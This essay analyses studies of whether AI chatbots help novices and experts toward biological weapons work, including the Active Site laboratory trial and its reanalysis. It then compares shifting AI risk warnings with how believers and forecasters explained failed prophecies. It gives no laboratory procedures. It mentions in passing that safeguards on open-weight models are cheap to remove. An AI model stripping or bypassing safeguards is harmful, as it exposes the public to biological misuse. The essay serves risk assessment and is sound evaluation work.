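A capability threshold depends on how much a model helps people, so a change in what counts as "help" can change the threshold's meaning even if its wording stays the same. To measure that help, or uplift, an evaluator has to decide who gets it, what task they attempt, what they would have used without the model, and how large an effect counts.

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on these choices. It might triple a beginner's score on a written test, make no difference to that beginner's work in a laboratory, and save an experienced virologist a month. All three results could be true at once. But suppose someone warned that AI would get beginners through the laboratory work, and a trial found that it didn't. If she responded by pointing to the month the virologist saved, she would be defending a different warning.

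The baseline is probably the easiest part to change without anyone noticing. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Her team found that these models were quite comparable in ability to the leading ones, and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. A new model may add little to what these free models offer, but a lot to what people could do with the internet of 2021. Small gains also accumulate. If each of five successive models raises users' success rate by 20% over the previous one, no single release looks dramatic, but together they raise the rate to about 2.5 times its original level.

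### From written plans to the laboratory

Researchers have made these four choices in very different ways. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early studies, in which people planned attacks on paper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave novices problems to solve on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which put novices in a laboratory.

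| Study | Who got the help | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Three groups of three or four students with no scientific training | Plan a biological attack | Nothing | "Potential for uplift" |
| RAND, January 2024 | 45 people with varied knowledge of biology and AI, in teams | Plan a biological attack | Internet | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Answer questions about creating a biological threat | Internet | No significant uplift |
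| Anthropic, 2025 | A small group of novices | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | People without the model | Scores reportedly 2.53 times as high |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | Internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices, about half of them with AI | Five laboratory tasks | Internet without AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

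"Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?" (2023) concluded that chatbots would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, but it did not compare the students' results with what they could have found using a search engine. RAND and OpenAI both added that comparison in January 2024.

OpenAI's finding of no significant uplift depended on how it judged significance. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, people with PhDs scored 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI compared the groups on several measures, and researchers who make many comparisons are likely to find a difference in one of them by chance. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each comparison. With ten comparisons, for example, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than one time in 200, rather than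 one in 20. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the scores but objected that OpenAI's correction was too strict and hid a real effect. Such a correction prevents false alarms, but in tests for dangerous abilities, missing a real one is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

Anthropic's 2025 trial gave a more positive result. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift notable and say it contributed to the company's decision to apply its level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier trials for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. With groups that small, one unusually good or bad plan can change the ratio a lot.

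Their own study gave people up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long assignment each. The 95% interval for the 4.16-fold improvement ran from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with available expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

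The ratio is measured from a low starting point. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on SecureBio's virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, slightly above the experts, while the latest models alone scored about twice as much as the novices. A model's own score is therefore a poor measure of uplift, because a beginner may not know what to ask it or which answer to trust. In this study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, so safeguards were not much of an obstacle.

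In the laboratory trial, participants, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The group with AI could choose among the leading models of summer 2025. The filters that normally block dangerous biology requests were off, so blocked answers probably don't explain the result.

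Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded compared with 55% of the others. They also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

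People on both sides can therefore quote the trial. "No significant uplift" is the result of the comparison that Hong and colleagues preregistered. "A 1.4-fold increase" is their best estimate afterwards, and it is compatible with no effect. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team said the result gave them some confidence that there was no large effect, which is weaker than saying there was none.

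How much this matters depends on which warning is being considered. In 2023, Amodei warned that many more people could gain the means for a large-scale attack. For the three core tasks together, the pooled model's estimate was a 1.32-fold increase, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% to about 9%. The top of the interval, 2.35, would raise it to only about 15%. That might still worry a government, but it falls well short of giving ordinary people a specialist's skills.

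In a post about the same trial, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, asked whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. This standard is stricter, because faster work or a higher success rate isn't enough to meet it. Five people completed the core tasks without AI, so the work was already possible for at least a few beginners.

### Why the novices failed

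Some people thought the laboratory result confirmed that written advice cannot replace hands-on experience. Others said that the models of mid-2025 were not advanced enough to help, which is a not-yet explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' records to find out why the models hadn't helped.

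The team reconstructed what the participants had done and read their conversations with the models. It looked closely at a step that requires no manual skill. In the task on molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA), participants first had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials passed this step by requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the right product, so it looked as if most had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it. Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, so they checked the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination and four had used the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had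 a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% it appeared to be. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the other 31 would have failed anyway. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the rest, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general.

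The transcripts showed that the models had often given incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already offered this explanation in February, when they reported that the models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and suggested wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of those colleagues, told Hindustan Times in May that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". The November reanalysis added a count of the people who had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could not work.

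Rodriguez and colleagues also found that, on the same problems, models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly written questions much better. In their illustration of the cloning task, a 2026 model recommends the right pieces and method, where a mid-2025 model got both wrong. Scores on the virology test have risen too. SecureBio has recorded 52% for a pre-release OpenAI model, up from o3's 44% and higher than every expert who took the test.

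The reanalysis compared answers and did not test whether better advice makes novices succeed. No new beginners used the 2026 models in a laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a newer test of how well models plan cloning work, has the same limitation and states that it does not directly measure whether models improve results at the bench. It also allows the model only one reply, whereas a real user could describe what went wrong and ask again.

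If wrong advice was holding the novices back, though, a repeat of the trial with 2026 models should show a clear difference at cloning, the one task at which people with AI did slightly worse than the internet group in 2025. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with AI would have completed the task instead of 12, or 32% instead of 16%. A new trial of the same size would probably detect a change that large. The full workflow is a much weaker test, because even if the number of people with AI who completed it doubled from four to eight, the gap between them and the five in the internet group could easily be luck.

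The notebooks from a repeat trial would be more informative than the final score. If novices with 2026 models chose the right pieces far more often but still failed at the bench, lack of manual skill would be a better explanation than bad advice. If they kept choosing the wrong pieces even though the models could identify the right ones, the problem would be getting that information out of the models.

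Rodriguez and colleagues write only that future studies "could find greater uplift", which no result would contradict. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected more specific predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which asked 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of the 2025 trial. Repeating the survey before a new trial would require people who attribute the 2025 results to the models used to say how much better they expect the new ones to do.

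### From novices to people with some training

Moulange argues that AI helps people with some expertise more than it helps novices, which changes who the warning is about. Wiblin interviewed him on 16 January 2026, a month before Hong and colleagues published the best evidence on novices, so Moulange was not explaining away their laboratory result. But he knew that several earlier, weaker studies had found little uplift for novices, and he gave this as one of his reasons.

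Moulange and his colleagues had sorted possible attackers into five types: novices, highly capable individuals, and three grades of organised group. His main evidence that those in the middle gain most came from Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped little and each of the next two models he mentioned helped more. OpenAI's 2024 scores fit the same pattern. People with PhDs gained more from GPT-4 than undergraduates did, although neither group's gain was statistically significant.

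The laboratory trial provides little evidence on this. Previous experience of biology made no detectable difference to how much AI helped participants grow cells. But almost all of them had very little experience, and a comparison among beginners can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

Moulange's argument makes a new prediction, that in a randomised laboratory trial AI should increase success more among trained biologists than it did among the novices. Anthropic's trials with PhDs consisted largely of written work. Novices also did well with AI on written problems but then got little from it in the laboratory, and the same could happen with PhDs.

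The prediction has a loophole, because the middle of the skill curve is in a different place for each task. Wiblin suggested, and Moulange agreed, that novices might gain most in the simplest chemical attacks because more skilled people could already carry them out. For the hardest projects, Wiblin thought perhaps only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to matter. This is sensible, but it would let someone explain away any disappointing trial by saying the participants were too skilled or not skilled enough. Forecasters can avoid this by stating before the trial where on the curve the participants are.

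Changing the type of attacker should also change how often we expect attacks. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and the access to materials to make a dangerous agent. A warning about the general public involves vastly more people, and even if only a tiny share of them wanted to kill on a large scale, there could be many attackers. Someone who changes their warning from novices to trained biologists should therefore usually expect fewer attackers, and should judge the new warning separately from the old one, as with the move from chatbots to genome models.

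Expected harm may rise even as the number of attackers falls. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes lowering the barriers to using advanced biology from raising the ceiling of harm. A threat model published by RAND in August 2026 separates attackers in a similar way. It suggests that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, while the risk of getting caught may work better against a well-funded group or a state programme. Evidence that AI helps one kind of attacker does not necessarily show that it helps the other.

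Like Moulange, most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed in February 2026, just after the laboratory result came out, said they were still more worried about sophisticated actors than novices. The article's example was a disgruntled virology postdoc. The fear is reasonable, but such a person already has most of the relevant skills, so AI would have to supply something else, such as speed or knowledge from a neighbouring field.

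The focus could move to people with even more expertise. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* called "super-expert capability uplift" the most challenging of the hard cases it planned to measure. Few such experts can be recruited, and it is difficult to design a task that they can't already do but could do with help. If a warning shifted to super-experts after studies of novices and PhDs found less uplift than expected, it would be very hard to test.

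### Is hands-on skill really a barrier?

For years the most common reassuring argument was that biology depends on tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to write down or teach because they come from experience or muscle memory. On 28 October 2026, eight months after the laboratory result, Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this barrier is much weaker than it sounds.

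Jia and colleagues mainly argue that the term covers very different skills. They think a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or in weeks without. Following a protocol correctly and recognising common failures take weeks to months to learn. Adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the foundational skills. They note that the United States awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some still at school, compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering living systems.

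Parts of the argument predate the laboratory result. Moulange said in January 2026 that the models' scores on the virology test had refuted the idea that AI could never overcome the tacit knowledge barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, went further and claimed that existing models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

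That was a bold claim about the models of the day, and the laboratory trial counts against it for novices. If those models could guide a beginner to a weapon, they should have helped more than four of 77 people complete three tasks. Brent and McKelvey could reply that they meant more skilled users, or that study participants are not "motivated users". They would then need to say who counts as motivated, so that someone could test the claim.

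Jia and colleagues' version of the argument predicts that people can learn basic laboratory work in weeks without a teacher. The trial partly supports this, because 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells within eight weeks, though far fewer completed all three core tasks. The reanalysis suggests that part of the AI group's shortfall came from bad plans rather than poor technique, which also fits the argument.

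But the argument weakens warnings about AI. If people can easily learn basic skills without a chatbot, a chatbot has less to add. And if hundreds of thousands of people already have those skills, a lack of motive explains the rarity of biological attacks better than a lack of skill does. That supports the rival view that a lack of know-how never held attackers back.

Jia and colleagues can avoid this because they accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. They said their next article would look at how AI is changing these barriers. The warning would then be that AI supplies the judgement and novices learn the rest through practice. This can also be tested, because beginners with current models should then have their biggest advantage over an internet-only group when an experiment goes wrong in a way that no manual describes. If AI helps them mainly with routine steps, the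 warning will be wrong about the kind of help AI gives.

Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis nine days later and were more cautious. Nelly Mak was an author of both pieces. They wrote that tacit knowledge helps a great deal in making any biological protocol work, and that model-written protocols alone are unlikely to turn a novice into an expert bioterrorist. The two articles are consistent if "barrier" means something that slows people down but doesn't necessarily stop them. But a reader who saw only the word "myth" in the title would expect novices to do much better than they did in 2025.

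### Threat models since 2024

Peppin and colleagues complained in December 2024 that claims about AI and biological risk rested on loose threat models. They wanted researchers to specify the kind of AI model and how it would increase the risk of physical harm, and then to follow the whole chain from a harmful intention to the release of a biological agent. The early studies covered only the start of that chain, testing whether people could find information and write a plan. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk, but they did not rule out that future models would. Some of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop AI models, and so had an interest in the answer, but they were right about what the early studies had left out.

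Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study linking chatbot information to the later steps, and Hong and colleagues then ran one for part of the laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues replaced single questions with hours of interaction. The reanalysis isolated one decision and showed how many people had got it wrong. Because of these studies, researchers know much more about where beginners fail than they did in 2024.

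Nobody can safely test the whole chain, so RAND and others still rely on what Guerra called "snapshots" of separate parts. She also asked whether a model could motivate someone to cause harm. Trials like Active Site's would miss that, because they measure what people can do once an organiser has given them the goal.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio has defended acting on weaker evidence in the meantime. According to the summary in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), he accepts that written tests of models have serious faults, but values them because developers can repeat them for every new model. He also argues that missing a real danger does far more harm than a false alarm, which is the reasoning behind the rule-out standard. Someone who shares his priorities can still predict how large a gain a repeat of the laboratory trial would find.

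## What do people do when a predicted catastrophe does not come?

People predicted catastrophes for particular dates long before AI, and psychologists and sociologists have studied what they did when the dates passed. The most famous study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from other planets. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would carry her followers to safety beforehand.

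The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group under false pretences and sat up with its members to wait for the saucers. In their account, Martin received a new message early the morning of the 21st, saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Believers who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press and welcomed curious strangers into the house.

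Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something they believe conflicts with something they know. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was false, so he may explain the failure away, and each new convert makes his explanation easier to believe. The psychologists expected this only of people who held the belief deeply, had acted on it in ways that were hard to undo, had predicted something specific enough to fail, could not deny that it had failed, and had fellow believers to support them. A warning that AI will "sooner or later" lead to an attack is not specific enough, so the theory does not apply to the people who issue it.

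### What the archive shows about Martin's group

For decades, readers took the story as evidence that believers become more fervent when events prove them wrong. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, the independent scholar Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with 1950s UFO magazines. He concluded that the book's main claims were false and that its authors knew it.

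The group had been looking for converts for months before the predicted flood. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, sent announcements of the flood to editors and publishers. The book says apparently nobody printed the first one, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, along with a promise of a book of Martin's teachings. The researchers' own notes describe Laughead and others working hard to persuade five visiting boys that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved. On 18 December, three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote that newspaper coverage had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

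The book also treated similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. The book placed this conversation in a period of minimal recruitment. On 18 December, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presented this as an example of the group's new zeal. Some saucers had failed to appear by then, but the predicted date of the flood had not yet passed.

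The researchers took an active part in the group they were studying. Martin believed that Riecken had special spiritual standing and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and when Riecken asked for help with his own doubts, Laughead said he had sacrificed too much to doubt. Riecken took this as confirmation of Festinger's theory. He then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens herself. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers made up about a third of the group, so nobody can tell what the rest would have done without them.

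Kelly's claim that Martin recanted needs qualifying. There is good evidence that Martin abandoned the prediction, but she did not plainly say that she had been wrong. In 1955 she told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and within two years she was telling a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. Her group had dissolved, and none of the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled defends the flood prophecy. Laughead reinterpreted the prophecy, suggesting in the same UFO magazine that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted, and Kelly found no record that he or his wife ever formally recanted.

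The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prediction failed. All three went on studying supposed alien messages while in Latin America. Kelly argues that this doesn't count, because Festinger and his colleagues were asking whether people kept a specific belief after events had refuted it. When Christ did not return in 1844, for example, nobody expected the disappointed believers to give up Christianity.

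Kelly and Gulyas describe different beliefs. Martin gave up the dated prediction but kept her central claim, that aliens were speaking to her. Someone who says "not yet" about AI also keeps their central claim. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much support the claim has apart from the failed prediction, and Martin's had very little.

Gulyas also doubted that flaws in the study undermine the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to think. An earlier essay, *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009), criticized scholars for reducing Festinger's theory to whether believers seek converts after a failure. Both points are fair, since people may well feel dissonance and deal with it in other ways. But the book became famous for claiming that a failed prophecy makes a group more zealous, and later studies have given that claim little support.

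### Do groups survive a failed prophecy?

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempt at a replication in 1962, a study of a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war. About 135 people entered underground shelters on 4 July and stayed there for 42 days. Melton (1985) reports in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that their leader then asked, "Did you have victory?", and they answered, "Yes, praise the Lord!" They reread the recorded prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. They believed God had been testing them and using them to warn a sleeping world. They made no extra effort to win converts, although reporters were watching.

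Kelly cites the same study as showing neither lasting conviction nor recruitment. Melton agrees about recruitment but describes testimonies of strengthened faith, which are hard to reconcile with Kelly's reading. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses also count against Festinger. Joseph Zygmunt found in 1970 that the Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions, and Richard Singelenberg found in 1989 that Dutch Witnesses' recruitment also suffered after their expectations for 1975 were not met.

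Robert Balch's work is the most useful for thinking about repeated warnings, because his team followed one group, a small Baha'i sect in Montana, for over fifteen years. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted that a nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980, and Balch and two students spent that night in the sect's fallout shelters. In their first report, published in 1983, Balch and two colleagues found that the failed prediction had reduced the group's size, conviction and enthusiasm.

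Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, nevertheless went on to set many more dates. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) counted twenty between 1980 and 1995 in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*. The two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have expected, issuing confident press releases before each date and calling for recruits again afterwards. Most members instead developed their own disclaimers and excuses, which let them stay loyal to Jensen without taking each new date very seriously.

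Members also prepared less for the next major prediction, in 1986. In 1980 they had built shelters and stocked them with food, but they had since dismantled them. Jensen now said there were tunnels under the city and his followers could gather everything they needed in three days. How much people prepare for a danger can therefore reveal more about their beliefs than what they say. The restrictions AI developers place on biology questions are likewise evidence of what the developers believe.

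Scholars disagree about how often groups survive a failed prophecy. Melton argued that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups, because a prediction is only one part of what holds them together. A later review, *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists* (Dawson, 1999), also concluded that many groups survive. Kelly disagrees in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), a companion to his archival study. He argues that groups most often end after a failed prophecy, and that the literature suffers from survivorship bias. Researchers can easily find and interview a group that still exists, but one that broke up within weeks may leave nothing to study.

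Some of the groups counted as surviving a failed prediction had in fact collapsed. Kelly recounts that two of the five groups Melton used as examples broke up immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor even though his own source had reported its end. Both Melton and Dawson also counted Martin's group as a survivor.

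This is a strong correction, though counting groups gives a few dozen UFO believers the same weight as tens of thousands of Christians awaiting the Second Coming. Survivorship bias also affects how we see AI warnings. Suppose 100 people warned in 2023 that AI would soon enable biological attacks, and 60 of them had changed their minds by 2026. A journalist who then interviews people still giving the warning will meet only the other 40, and may conclude that people who give it never change their minds.

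### How believers explained failed dates

The simplest explanation for a failed prophecy is that somebody got the date wrong. William Miller, a student of the Bible, had already revised his date for Christ's return when his followers gathered to await it on 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, Miller wrote, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment." Some of his estimated 50,000 followers calculated new dates, including one in 1854. Melton reports that fewer people accepted a new date after each disappointment, even if some of the people who moved the date never acknowledged this loss of support.

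Believers can also say that the event happened, but where nobody could see it. Hiram Edson, a leader of the Millerites in New York State, decided the day after the disappointment that Miller had been right about the date but wrong about the event. In his view, Christ had entered the inner part of the heavenly sanctuary for the first time on 22 October, rather than leaving the sanctuary to come to Earth. Those who agreed with Edson became the Seventh-day Adventists.

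Melton calls this spiritualization and regards it as the usual way groups cope with failed predictions in the long run. They replace a visible event that could fail to happen with an invisible one that he calls "unfalsifiable". Jehovah's Witnesses had expected the existing world order to end in 1914, but later taught instead that Christ had begun to rule invisibly in heaven that year.

In *How Prophecy Succeeds*, Chryssides (2010) distinguishes four periods in the Jehovah's Witnesses' calculations, including a new chronology in 1935. He objects that neither biblical scholars nor the Witnesses share Festinger's idea of prophecy as a prediction that can fail. Believers may understand prophecy that way, but an author can't use a statement that was never a prediction to ask people to act by a certain date.

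George Turner, a follower of the English prophet Joanna Southcott, combined the two methods. In 1814 Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child, and several doctors agreed that she was pregnant. No child came, and she died soon afterwards. Turner told her followers that God had taken the child to heaven straight from the womb, which nobody could check. He then made a prediction that people could check, that the child would return in 1820. When the child did not appear, Turner lost his credibility to a rival who said that the return would follow a testing period of indefinite length, a claim that lasted longer because no date could refute it.

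A third explanation is that somebody prevented the catastrophe. According to Martin's message, the flood was cancelled because of her own group. After each failure, Jensen and Chase said that God had granted a reprieve, which gave them more time to find recruits. Believers who explain a failure this way can treat the absence of the catastrophe as evidence of their own importance. The explanation can be true of some dangers, since vaccines do prevent epidemics, but then there should be evidence of prevention besides the absence of harm.

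Balch and colleagues recorded several more explanations. Chase had predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York on 29 November 1992. Nearly three months later, terrorists set off a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center. Chase found a verse in the Book of Daniel about lives being prolonged "for a season and a time", took a season to mean three months, and claimed that he was right to the second. Three months from his predicted date was the end of February, two days after the bombing. In October 1994, after several more failed predictions, he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

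He and Jensen also argued that they had a duty to warn people even if the date was uncertain. They said that if they had kept quiet and New York had been destroyed, they would have been responsible for the deaths. This argument resembles the one for the rule-out standard, and neither gives any reason to think that the danger is real. Someone who keeps repeating a warning should be able to explain what she learned when the earlier ones did not come true.

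### What experts say when their forecasts fail

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts explained their mistakes in similar ways. In the second part of a study published in 1998, he went back to 38 specialists on the Soviet Union, 26 on South Africa and 29 on Canada, years after collecting their forecasts, when events had shown who was right. Some had said in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become harsher.

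Specialists who had been wrong defended themselves in four main ways:

- An outside shock upset the conditions that the forecast depended on.
- The predicted event almost happened. Hardliners in Moscow did attempt a coup in 1991, and some specialists thought that South Africa would have gone the other way without F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.
- The event is still coming, and the forecast was merely early. Tetlock called this the off-on-timing defence.
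- Politics is so unpredictable that one failed forecast proves little.

The off-on-timing defence is the closest to "not yet". Unlike the claim that the Soviet coup nearly succeeded, which historians can check against the events of 1991, saying that a forecast was early amounts to making a new forecast, often without a deadline. In 1995 Quebec voted against independence by about one percentage point. A specialist who had expected Canada to break up could reasonably have said afterwards that it might still happen, and could say the same three decades later, with Quebec still part of Canada.

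Most of the specialists whose forecasts had failed did not seriously revise their beliefs. Those who relied heavily on the defences tended to stay as confident in their understanding of the country as before, while those who used them little became less confident. People who disliked ambiguity and preferred simple explanations used the defences most. Tetlock said that any of the defences might be correct in a particular case; the coup, for example, might really have succeeded. But it would be a strange coincidence if the defences were correct mainly when used by people who disliked ambiguity.

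*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes a much larger project that took Tetlock almost twenty years. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and are more willing to change their minds. He had asked them beforehand how likely various outcomes were, so he could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each surprise should have changed their beliefs. Foxes changed theirs by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by only 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed theirs in the wrong direction.

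The forecaster in the earlier example should have lowered her belief in the central claim from 70% to 32% after a quiet year. Based on these figures, she would lower it to about 48% if she updated like the average fox. If she updated like the average hedgehog, she would lower it only to 63%, yet she could still truthfully say that she had taken the quiet year into account.

Collins also describes two defences that may especially tempt people who warn about catastrophes. Some experts said they had made the right mistake, because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, and the hedgehogs still did worse. Others said that his questions covered too short a period and that long-term trends would prove them right. But the hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so at most a few of them could be right about where the world was heading.

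Many experts asked Tetlock to take into account how close their own predictions had come, but hardly any extended this near-miss defence to people who had predicted something else. Many also remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they actually had. A forecaster who has not written down her estimates may therefore honestly believe that she expected a quiet year all along.

Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes, made a different mistake. When Tetlock asked experts to judge many detailed scenarios in which Canada would break up or stay together, their probabilities added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%, instead of 100%. Analysts of biological risk also divide the danger into many routes, each with its own type of attacker and weapon. If they estimate each route separately and add the results, they could easily exaggerate the total, even with no wish to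 protect an earlier forecast.

### A secular warning with a date

Unlike most AI warnings, the 2008 report *World at Risk* put a date on its prediction. It came from a US congressional commission on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. The report said that unless the world acted decisively and urgently, it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

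The forecast specified an attacker, a type of harm, a date and a rough probability. By the end of 2013, no terrorist attack of the kind the commission had in mind had happened. A determined defender could have cited several events, but counting any of them as a success would be like Chase claiming the World Trade Center bombing. In April 2013, somebody posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but they killed nobody. The same month, prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, because US law defines the term broadly enough to include ordinary bombs. In August, sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, but Western governments blamed the Syrian state.

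A better defence would be that the world did act, since the commission had made its forecast conditional on inaction, much as Amodei made his 2023 warning conditional on missing guardrails. But Graham and Talent had already weakened this defence. In a January 2010 report card, the commission gave the government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack. In 2011 the two men's new research centre published another report card, which found the country unprepared for a large-scale attack. These grades were mainly for response rather than prevention, so they don't prove that nobody stopped an attack, but they make it hard to argue that the world had acted as decisively as the commission asked.

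The missed prediction should lower our confidence in the commission's estimate. Suppose that by "more likely than not" the commission meant 55%, that a critic's estimate was 5%, and that we initially found the two equally credible. The chance of no attack was 45% under the commission's estimate and 95% under the critic's. After 2013, our confidence in the commission's estimate should therefore have fallen from 50% to 32%. That is a substantial drop, but it does not refute the broader claim that terrorists might one day use a biological weapon.

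### How far the comparison with AI goes

Every explanation in the table has a counterpart in arguments about AI, although nobody has to be acting in bad faith to use one.

| Explanation for the missing harm | Earlier case | Counterpart in AI warnings | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date was wrong | Millerites who chose 1854 | The danger lies in the next model | Tests of the current model, and whether the speaker lowered her estimate |
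| It happened in another form | Chase and the World Trade Center | Counting a computer break-in as a fulfilled warning about biology | What the warning said beforehand |
| Somebody prevented it | Martin's cancelled flood | Safeguards stopped the misuse | Records of blocked requests and banned accounts |
| It almost happened | Soviet specialists and the 1991 coup | A more capable swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe | How much would have had to be different |
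| It was right to warn anyway | Jensen and Chase's duty to warn | Treating a threshold as reached because tests cannot rule it out | The probability of the danger and the cost of the precaution |

AI warnings have an advantage in the last column because researchers can test a chatbot, which nobody could do with the heavenly sanctuary. Scores on SecureBio's virology test rose independently of anyone's warnings about biological attacks. Martin had no comparable measurement showing that the flood was getting closer.

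Chase cited what he called signs, including a comet, a lunar eclipse and a gathering of rival Baha'is in New York. He could pick any events that fell near his date and ignore the rest. A person who cites only the AI tests with alarming results does much the same. The virology test is better evidence, at least about what a model can do, because its designers set the questions in advance and a model could have scored badly.

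Another difference is that religious prophets tend to claim certainty, while many people who warn about AI speak of risks and probabilities. Jensen wrote that a religion that could not predict the exact moment of the apocalypse lacked divine guidance. The specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave such low annual probabilities that they have little to explain after a year without a catastrophe.

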